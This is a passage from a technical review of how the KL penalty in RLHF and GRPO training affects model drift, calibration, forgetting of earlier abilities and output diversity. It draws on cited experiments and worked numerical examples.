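Training begins at the reference model, so a short run or a low learning rate also keeps the model close to it. Near the starting point, KL grows with roughly the square of the change in the model. In the two-token example, moving the log-odds from 0 to 0.2 gives a KL of 0.005 nats, and moving them from 0 to 0.4 gives 0.02. Taking twice as many steps in the same direction, or steps twice as large, can therefore quadruple the KL. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty acted much like stopping early. A sweep of short runs may barely test the penalty, because the models never drift far enough for it to have much effect.

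PPO also limits the size of each update through clipping. If an answer's probability has already changed by more than a set fraction since the model wrote it, clipping removes the incentive to push it further in the same direction. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues) distinguishes clipping, which keeps the model near its current version, from the KL penalty, which keeps it near the starting model. Clipping slows drift from the starting model, but the drift can still accumulate. If a token's probability rises by 20% in each of ten batches, it ends up about six times its starting value.

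Drift does not have to grow without limit when β is zero. Lambert shows a run of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained with GRPO and no KL penalty on about a million sampled answers. The KL rose at first and then fluctuated while the reward kept improving. One run is not enough to tell which restraint limited the drift.

### What a sweep needs to report

The most useful figure to report beside β is the KL each run reached, measured in nats per whole answer on a stated set of prompts. It lets researchers compare models that have drifted equally far, as Tang and Munos did. To convert β from one experiment to another, they also need the spread of rewards under the reference model, any normalization, and typical answer lengths. The KL estimator and its placement determine which divergence, if any, the code penalizes.

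The effect of β also depends on the number of steps, the learning rate, and whether the KL was still rising when training stopped. Two runs with different β may have the same KL after 200 steps and very different KLs after 2,000. In a sweep that ended at 200 steps, β would appear to have no effect.

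## Measurements of calibration before and after preference training

The exponential factor that reduces diversity at a small β can also make a model overconfident. A model trained only to predict text may spread its probability over several answers because it cannot identify the right one. Reinforcement learning rewards it for putting nearly all that probability on the most likely answer.

### How a reward for correct answers raises confidence

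Suppose a model cannot tell apart the questions in a large group, each of which has two options. The reference model gives its favored option a probability of 70% on each question, and that option is correct on 70% of them, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the favored option earns 0.7 points on average and the other option earns 0.3. If the model cannot learn on which questions the favored option is wrong, training can respond only to this average difference of 0.4 points. The target then multiplies the favored option's 7-to-3 odds by exp(0.4/β).

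| Model | Probability of the favored option | How often it is correct | Calibration error | Average reward of sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.58 |
| Target at β = 1 | 78% | 70% | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Target at β = 0.1 | 99% | 70% | 0.29 | 0.70 |

The model samples the less likely option less often, so reward rises even though the model has learned nothing new about the questions. If training did teach it the right answer to every question, higher confidence would be justified. At β = 1, the target would then always favor the correct option but be underconfident, with an average confidence of only 77%.

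Pretraining penalizes this kind of overconfidence. Its loss is the average of −log of the probability given to the correct answer. If a model is right 70% of the time, raising its confidence from 70% to 99% without improving its accuracy would increase this loss from 0.61 to 1.39 nats. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment from a certain family, such as lowering the probability of the leading answer wherever confidence is 70%, would reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining finds such adjustments when they are easy to learn. Training on rewards has no comparable tendency to correct confidence.

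### Models before and after training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known measurement. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, calibration error rose from 0.007 in the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams, so post-training probably changed the model's confidence without greatly changing its accuracy. The comparison covers every step of post-training, and OpenAI published few details about those steps.

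Confidence is easier to measure on multiple-choice questions because one token gives the whole answer. For open questions, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled several answers, used another model to group those with the same meaning (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), and took the share of answers in the largest group as the confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, but models trained to follow instructions were not.

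Pretrained models also lost this reliability when they reasoned step by step before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can correct its confidence only if it can predict the distribution of its own final answers before it starts writing, which is harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. Comparing a pretrained model that answers directly with a finished model that reasons first would therefore mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of training after pretraining.

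Some smaller open models show larger calibration errors than GPT-4. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured errors between 0.142 and 0.201 on multiple-choice questions for three models trained with DPO and one that they list as an RLHF model. They attribute the errors to preference collapse, arguing that a model that has learned to favor one of two replies too strongly also favors one of four options too strongly, whether or not that option is correct. The figures do not show how large the error usually is, because they chose these models partly for their poor calibration, and they note that Meta's own version of Llama-3.1-8B had decent calibration.

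Training on verifiable rewards can have the same effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy improved, but average confidence also rose, and the paper's measure of calibration error increased from 0.312 to 0.362. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) likewise found that GRPO made a model more confident in its wrong answers as well as its correct ones. Before training, its confidence in wrong answers had varied widely.

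*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) examines relative calibration, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. GRPO made this worse too. The paper's alternative training method prevented the decline in Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy, so higher accuracy does not have to reduce relative calibration.

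### What a change of temperature can undo

Sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and renormalizes. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. As *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes, users mostly set the temperature by hand to change how varied the text seems, but developers can also fit it to questions with known answers. They can use the fitted temperature only to compute confidence and generate text at a different temperature.

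Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured the calibration of an RLHF model trained to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor at first, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three evaluations. On a two-option question, that temperature lowers a confidence of 99% to 86%. They describe the test as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

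The formula for the target distribution gives the condition for an exact repair. At temperature T, the target becomes

π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/T) · exp( r(y) / (βT) )

This equals the reference model's distribution only if

r(y) / β = (T − 1) · log π_ref(y) + constant

The reward must therefore rise in proportion to the log-probability that the reference model gave each answer, at the same rate for every question. Training then only sharpens the original distribution, and setting the right temperature restores it.

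A reward for correctness nearly meets this condition when the model learns nothing new. If the reference model is calibrated and gives its favored option probability p, the average reward difference between the two options is 2p − 1. For moderate p, this is nearly proportional to the log-odds. The next table extends the earlier example to other confidence levels, using a temperature of 5.72, chosen to restore calibration exactly on the 70% questions.

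| Reference model's confidence | Target at β = 0.1 | Target after the temperature change |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 77% | 55% |
| 70% | 99.2% | 70% |
| 90% | 99.996% | 86% |
| 99% | over 99.9999% | 93% |

A single temperature corrects calibration over most of the range but leaves the model underconfident on the easiest questions. This may partly explain why a single temperature worked on three evaluations for Kadavath and colleagues.

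Rescaling by a positive temperature does not change which option is most likely. If errors in the reward model led the model to prefer option A regardless of the question, it would still rank A first at any such temperature, even on questions where A is wrong.

Training can also erase differences in confidence. Suppose the reference model was 60% confident on half of the questions and 90% on the other half, and training moved both groups to 99%. A temperature of about 4.2 would lower both to 75%, which matches the average accuracy, so the measured calibration error would be zero. But a user could no longer use the model's confidence to tell the harder questions from the easier ones.

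Software applies the temperature to one token at a time and renormalizes after each, which gives a different distribution from raising the probability of the whole answer to the power 1/T. The condition above therefore guarantees an exact repair for a one-token choice but not for a longer answer. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token, since RLHF does not shift calibration by the same amount everywhere. It reports improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

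Xiao, Hou and colleagues compared a fitted temperature with further supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The table gives calibration errors on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions from a source that neither method used.

| Model | After preference training | Fitted temperature | Further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
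| OLMo-2-7B | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

The temperature worked at least as well as fine-tuning for two models but recovered little calibration for the other two. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy on these questions for all four models, with Vicuna's rising from 52% to 62%. A model can have low calibration error without being accurate. When Xiao, Hou and colleagues trained a model only to reduce calibration error, the error fell almost to zero because the model guessed at random with 25% confidence. Slocum and colleagues also report better calibration with Soft Preference Learning, which changes the KL penalty.

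### Confidence stated in words

A model can assign an answer a probability of 99% and still write that it is 70% sure, because the stated figure is just more text that the model generates. Measuring the calibration of one kind of confidence therefore does not show whether the other is calibrated.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared sampled and stated probabilities in five finished models. They sampled ten answers and used the share of the most common one as its estimated probability. They also asked each model for one guess with a stated probability, or for four guesses with a probability for each. These are the calibration errors on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

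| Model | Sampled answers | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Asking for one guess helped only slightly, and it increased the error for both Claude models. Asking for four guesses helped all five models, perhaps because they had to consider alternatives. Step-by-step reasoning did not improve stated confidence.

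Fitting a temperature also reduced calibration error more for stated confidence than for confidence estimated from sampled answers. For GPT-4, the error fell from 0.201 to 0.084 when the model stated its confidence in a single guess, but only from 0.219 to 0.165 with sampling. One likely reason is that the estimated confidence is 100% when all ten samples agree, and changing the temperature can't lower it.

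Tian and colleagues compared Llama-2-70B before and after RLHF and found that the calibration of its probabilities generally got worse. Their tables of stated confidence cover only finished models, so they do not show whether preference training made stated confidence better or worse calibrated.

Reward models may discourage expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that an OpenAssistant reward model scored plain answers 4.03 on average and answers with a hedging phrase −1.86. Under the formula for the target, this difference of 5.89 points multiplies the odds of the plain wording over the hedged one by about 360, even at β = 1. The language models in that study produced expressions of certainty more often than expressions of doubt even at the maximum sampling temperature.

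Newer methods train confidence directly. One approach has the model state its confidence as a number after its answer and rewards it with a proper scoring rule, under which the best strategy is to state the true probability of being right. With a squared-error rule, a model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.21 points on average if it states 70% and 0.29 if it states 99%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that sampling this number adds noise to training, so it computes confidence with a separate differentiable function instead. It reports better accuracy and calibration on mathematics and code. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) trains on the gap between a model's predicted and actual success, and also reports gains in accuracy and calibration.

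### Studies that varied the penalty

The before-and-after comparisons don't show whether the KL penalty or its weakness caused the loss of calibration, because the reward, the data and the length of training could each have caused it. No published study appears to have varied only β in RLHF and measured calibration error against correct answers.

In the closest experiment, *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, with reverse KL and several other divergences. Calibration error grew during training, but it grew less with a larger β. This error measured how well the model's probabilities predicted which of two replies a labeler had preferred, not whether its answers were correct.

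They also prove that the calibration errors of two models differ by at most 2 · √(2 · KL). A model very close to a well-calibrated reference must therefore be well calibrated too. But calibration error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative when the KL is above 0.125 nats. In the 70% example, the target at β = 1 has a KL of 0.015 nats. The bound allows the error to rise by up to 0.35, but it actually rises by 0.08.

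*Where to Look* (2026) used GRPO with different values of β to train an agent to explore a scene until it reached a given viewpoint and then stop. The rate of false stops, which is related to calibration, rose from 2.4% before reinforcement learning to 10.9% at β = 0.05 and 23.5% at β = 0.01. The overall success rate fell from 24.8% to 15.0% and 9.4%, so the weaker penalty damaged the agent's ability to do the task as well as its judgment of when it had finished.

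At the small β common in GRPO, the penalty may be too weak to protect calibration. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* analyzes the usual penalty, which adds the k₃ estimator of KL to the loss. If a token becomes more likely than it was under the reference model, the penalty pulls it back with a strength below β, however large the increase. At β = 0.01, that is less than a hundredth of the push from an advantage of 1. Pushes from different answers can partly cancel, so this comparison does not determine the result of training.

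In a decisive experiment, researchers would train one supervised model against one reward model at β values from 0.01 to 1, using several seeds and tuning the learning rate for each β. At regular checkpoints, they would record the KL per answer and measure the calibration of multiple-choice probabilities, agreement among sampled answers, and stated confidence on the same questions. Fitting a temperature to each checkpoint would separate simple sharpening from calibration error that a temperature cannot correct. If checkpoints from different runs had the same calibration error at the same KL, β would matter only through the KL distance it allows, as Gao and colleagues found for gold reward.

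## Experiments on forgetting and distance from the starting model

Developers often credit the KL penalty with preventing forgetting, since a model that has barely changed can't have lost much. But a model can also stay close to its starting point without a penalty, for example because training is short or because it learns only from its own answers. If staying close protects old abilities whatever the cause, raising β is only one way to get that protection, and it may have more drawbacks than the others.

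### Benchmark losses in InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives scores for the largest, 175-billion-parameter model at each stage of training. The test prompts in this table included a few solved examples, and higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
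| SQuAD (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

RLHF accounts for most of the loss on SQuAD and translation, but on other tests most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning. Without solved examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 15.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 13.1 after RLHF. The split between stages is approximate, because RLHF started from a model fine-tuned for fewer epochs than the one that scored 15.8. Still, a KL penalty toward a fine-tuned model cannot recover performance already lost in fine-tuning.

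The researchers therefore also tried GPT-3 itself as the reference model. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised β as high as 2.0, 100 times their default. Scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover, and the learned reward on held-out prompts fell sharply. In a separate sweep, human ratings were highest when β was about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor when it was 0 or 2.

Mixing in pretraining text worked better. It adds this term to the objective:

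γ · E[ log π(x) ]

Here x is a passage from the pretraining corpus and γ sets the weight of the term. With γ at 20 or more, the 1.3-billion-parameter model recovered its SQuAD and DROP scores with little loss of reward, and a γ of 27.8 worked well at every model size. But when the researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on both tests started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

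The two remedies act on different text. The KL penalty compares the models only on answers to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and rarely resembled a reading test. The pretraining term covers a broad range of writing. Up to a constant, it is also a forward KL from the corpus, so it heavily penalizes a model for losing the ability to predict text it once could. The experiment changed both the data and the direction of the KL, so it cannot separate their effects, though the paper credits the data.

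Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that a KL term computed on the current task does not guarantee that a model keeps its broader knowledge. They found that open models trained to reason with verifiable rewards had become worse at perception and at staying faithful to their sources. Their remedy also adds general data to training.

### Forgetting at equal performance on a new task

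In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that had no KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO on the language models and a simpler algorithm on the robot model, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

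A training method can appear to cause little forgetting because the model has barely learned the new task. To control for this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best retention of old abilities at each level of accuracy on the new task. For the language models, they measured retention on six benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. For the robot model, they measured how well it could still open and close drawers.

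As models improved on the new task, their scores on the old tasks barely changed under reinforcement learning but fell under supervised fine-tuning. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp losses on the old tasks. The example solutions for mathematics came from another model, DeepSeek-R1, so they may have been very unlike anything Qwen would write. Supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so larger size did not prevent it.

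To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers needed far more training runs than was practical with language models, so they used a small image classifier. They first trained it on pictures of digits and clothing, then only on telling whether a digit was odd or even. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different output distributions were equally accurate. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

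The same curve relating forgetting to KL fit both training methods. The forward KL between the original and trained classifiers, measured on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse KL, which RLHF penalizes, explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. For the language models, the forward KL explained 71%, so the often-quoted R² of 0.96 overstates how closely forgetting follows KL in practice.

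Shenfeld and colleagues went beyond correlation in two further experiments with the classifier. In the first, they worked out which labels would change the original distribution least while always being correct. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a classifier trained by reinforcement learning preserved old abilities as well as that classifier had. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to protect old abilities through the distribution it arrives at, which supervised training can also reach with the right examples.

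### Why reinforcement learning stays close without a penalty

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and usually makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two features by training on the chemistry questions with four methods.

| Method | Source of the answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
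| GRPO | The model in training | Yes | Little |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model in training | No | Little |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | Substantial |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Another model | No | Substantial |

The difference came from the source of the answers. Training on the model's own current answers (on-policy training) also reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL. This counts against the explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), which credited how reinforcement learning weights good and bad answers.

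On-policy training can strengthen only answers that the model already gives. If the model samples answers, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest, it moves toward its own distribution restricted to correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that give only correct answers, this one has the smallest reverse KL from the original model.

For example, a model might give the correct answers A and B with probabilities of 45% and 15%, and a wrong answer, C, with 40%. The table shows two ways to reach 99% accuracy. The model can keep its 3-to-1 ratio between A and B, or it can imitate a teacher that always writes B.

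| Model | A | B | C (wrong) | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 15% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on its own correct answers | 74.25% | 24.75% | 1% | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| Trained on the teacher's answers | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.91 | 1.76 |

Both trained models earn the same reward, so the objective has the same value for both when β = 0. The model that training reaches depends on where the answers come from.

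As β approaches zero, the target distribution also drops the wrong answer and keeps the original ratio between A and B. By the theorem, unpenalized training should end up at the same distribution, so with right-or-wrong rewards, a small penalty and no penalty lead toward nearly the same model. But the learned rewards used in RLHF rarely give two answers exactly the same score. Without a penalty, the best model then always gives the top-scoring answer and may be far from the starting model, so the theorem gives much less reason to expect RLHF to stay close to that starting point.

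Even with right-or-wrong rewards, the proof assumes that each round of training fits the accepted answers almost exactly, and it covers a class of models that does not generally include neural networks. Real training also drifts by chance between equally good answers, as the path-finding experiment showed. If the model in the example drifted until it gave A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each, its forward KL would be 1.53 nats, which would still leave it much closer to the original than the model that copied the teacher. A model can lose most of its variety and still stay relatively close to its starting point, so limited forgetting does not show that it has kept its diversity.

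### Old and new modes

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, used a simulation to show when reinforcement learning does not forget more than supervised fine-tuning. The usual description of reverse KL as mode-seeking suggests that it should forget more, because it could abandon old peaks of the distribution for a new one. Their target distribution had two bell curves, a larger one for prior knowledge and a smaller one for the new task. They measured learning and forgetting by the model's overlap with each curve.

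When the model was a single bell curve, it had to leave the old peak to reach the new one. As expected, it lost less of the old peak under forward KL. By the time the overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, the overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL.

The result reversed when the model had two bell curves, one already near the old peak and the other some distance from the new one. Training with forward KL used samples from the new task, so it stretched the second curve toward them and took probability away from the first, reducing the overlap with the old peak by 0.12. Training with reverse KL used the model's own samples, and it moved the second curve to the new peak while leaving the first almost unchanged. When the new peak was farther away, reverse KL began to cause forgetting too. Chen and colleagues argue that language models are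 closer to the two-curve case, since they already have many separate abilities.

Forgetting depends on whether the training target includes the old behavior, as well as on the direction of the KL. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows, in a similar two-peak model, that the optimum of forward KL on new data alone leaves no probability on the old peak. The reverse KL it is compared with has a target that includes the old behavior. If old examples make up 10% of the supervised data, the forward KL optimum keeps exactly 10% of the probability on the old peak. This fits the InstructGPT result, where training on text from the pretraining corpus recovered abilities that a stronger KL penalty had not.

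### Training with and without the penalty

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). They measured forgetting as the average fall in accuracy across the tasks left out of training, a mathematics test and two safety tests. The supervised models learned from correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with β = 0.05. These are the results for the two larger models, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

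| Model | Task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

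Supervised training could cause severe forgetting. Llama's win rate against GPT-4 on a set of chat prompts fell from 41.6% to zero after supervised training on the Countdown puzzle, but was 42.0% after GRPO on the same puzzle.

GRPO had a penalty and supervised fine-tuning did not, so the penalty could have explained the difference. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the GRPO runs with β = 0. This is the clearest test of β because it changes only the penalty and measures both learning and forgetting. The balance between the two was similar with and without the penalty, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting does not come from the penalty.

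The exception, Llama on IFEval, also lost the most on other tasks of the six GRPO runs in the table, so the penalty may matter mainly when there is forgetting to prevent. The test covers only two values of β, short runs of two epochs and rewards from automatic checks, so it provides little evidence about a long RLHF run that is exploiting a flawed reward model.

The correlation between KL and forgetting does not show that a KL penalty improves the trade-off between learning a new task and forgetting old ones. Raising the penalty coefficient β usually reduces KL, but it also reduces how much the model learns. Suppose an unpenalized run first gains 5 points on the new task while losing 1 point elsewhere, and later reaches a gain of 10 and a loss of 3. A penalized run that ends with a gain of 5 and a loss of 1 has forgotten less, but the developer could have gotten the same scores by stopping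 the unpenalized run early. The penalty improves the trade-off only if it yields the same gain with a smaller loss.

Other experiments that varied β show how costly the protection can be:

- The InstructGPT sweep gave up a large amount of reward without fully recovering the benchmark scores.
- *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging the weights of the models before and after RLHF gave a much better trade-off.
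- *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that GRPO with β = 0.1 kept the model closest to its starting point but scored more than five points lower than GRPO alone on the tasks themselves.

The strongest evidence for the penalty comes from the path-finding experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a very weak penalty best balanced keeping old pairs of nodes with learning new ones. But the model was tiny and was trained for a long time after it had mastered its task, which gave random drift more chance to do damage.

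### How on-policy the data must be

If a model's own answers protect its old abilities, supervised fine-tuning on those answers might work as well as reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues found that the result depends on when the answers are sampled. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers sampled once from the original model still caused severe forgetting. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task even after ten epochs. When they sampled fresh answers at the start of each epoch, the model matched ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the new task with little or no forgetting.

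Training on a model's own answers can also preserve its performance on earlier tasks. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks, mixing in answers that each model had written for earlier ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost an average of 13.93 points on earlier tasks without these answers, 2.29 points when they equaled 1% of the data, and 0.65 points at 10%.

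Several other studies from 2026 also found that on-policy training causes less forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models on one task after another and found little forgetting with reinforcement learning but severe forgetting with supervised fine-tuning. *GFT* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning also produced the largest KL and the most forgetting in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

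Supervised fine-tuning does not always do worse than reinforcement learning, however. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a smaller Qwen3 model and a Gemma model on solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The smaller Qwen3 model beat the reinforcement learning models on hard science questions outside the training data, while the Gemma model forgot much more widely. The paper attributes this difference to the fact that a Qwen model already writes much as its teacher does. This supports the idea that distance from the starting model matters more than whether the method is supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

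### Drift that the training prompts do not reveal

KL on the new task is a convenient predictor of forgetting because developers can measure it during training. But in experiments by Chen and colleagues, forward KL correlated only moderately with forgetting (0.52).

| Task and method | Forward KL | Loss elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, supervised on its own earlier answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
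| MMLU, supervised on the 70B model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Countdown, GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Of the two supervised runs, the one with the larger KL forgot slightly less on MMLU. The GRPO run on Countdown had more than ten times the KL of the first supervised run and forgot almost nothing. Answers to the two tasks may differ greatly in length, which would make their total KLs hard to compare. A KL limit that is safe for one task may therefore be far too strict or too loose for another.

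*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that KL between outputs does not fully predict forgetting. It studies the same Qwen model as Shenfeld and colleagues, trained on science questions, and examines the attention heads, which pass information between tokens. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits than supervised fine-tuning, but it also learned the new task more slowly, which may partly explain the difference.

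One model can drift less than another on the training task but more on other tasks. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and keeps the direction that scores well. After the first task, KL on that task was 0.21 nats for evolution strategies and 0.38 for GRPO. But across training, evolution strategies' drift on other tasks, relative to drift on the task in training, was 2.34 times as large. A developer who measured KL only on the training task would have wrongly judged the evolution strategies model to be the more conservative one.

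The theory points to the same weakness. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the loss on an old task by the KL on that task's own prompts. A score between 0 and 1 can fall by at most √(KL/2), the same limit that applies to gains in a bounded reward. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 10 percentage points on 1,000-token answers would require the KL to average at most 0.00002 nats per token. The usual penalty limits only the KL on the new task, which provides no such guarantee.

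## What released models and their training recipes show

Most experiments on the KL penalty start from a supervised fine-tuned model, so they cannot show how much diversity fine-tuning had already removed. If it removed a lot, a penalty toward the fine-tuned model has little diversity left to preserve. Some developers release their model after each stage of training, which lets researchers measure the diversity that remains after each one. Developers also report whether they used a penalty, and sometimes why.

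### Diversity after each stage of Olmo 3's training

Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summarization, story writing and contested questions of value. Twelve of the versions belong to three lines that share one pretrained base model, which is the thirteenth:

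- Think models reason step by step before answering. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million solutions written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and used answers from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

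Reinforcement learning in all three lines used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The researchers sampled 16 outputs for each prompt and averaged the embedding distance between the final answers, leaving out any reasoning before them. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
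|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, since two related teachers tend to write similar solutions. The Instruct line supports this explanation. It started from a model that narrow data had reduced to 38% of the base model's diversity, and supervised fine-tuning on broader data raised that to 62%. DPO then reduced diversity far more in Instruct than in Think, perhaps because Instruct had more diversity left.

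Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found that diversity fell sharply between supervised fine-tuning and the end of RLHF. They fine-tuned their reference model on summaries by many Reddit users, which probably made its outputs more varied than Think's at the same stage.

The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning barely affects diversity, because these models improved little on some tasks, and a model that has changed little keeps its diversity whatever the training method. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they scored between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

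Whether diversity appears to rise or fall also depends on the metric. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more similar even though their wording became more varied, so counting only n-grams would have shown a gain in diversity.

The researchers sampled at temperature 0.6, which can exaggerate differences between models. Suppose a base model splits evenly between two answers and a trained model gives one of them 80% of the time at temperature 1. Two samples then differ 50% of the time for the base model and 32% for the trained one, so the trained model keeps 64% of the base model's diversity. At temperature 0.6, the figures are 50% and 16%, and the trained model appears to keep only 33%. The ranking of the stages may stay the same at a different temperature, but the percentages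 would change. The percentages also come from a single model family at one size.

### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

Some of a base model's variety comes from mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of mistakes from a real loss of variety by measuring diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 outputs and once over only the correct ones. Suppose training lowers the embedding distance from 0.30 to 0.10 among all outputs, and from 0.22 to 0.10 among correct ones. The drop among correct outputs is 0.12, or 60% of the total drop of 0.20. That 60% is real narrowing, and the remaining 40% comes from making fewer mistakes.

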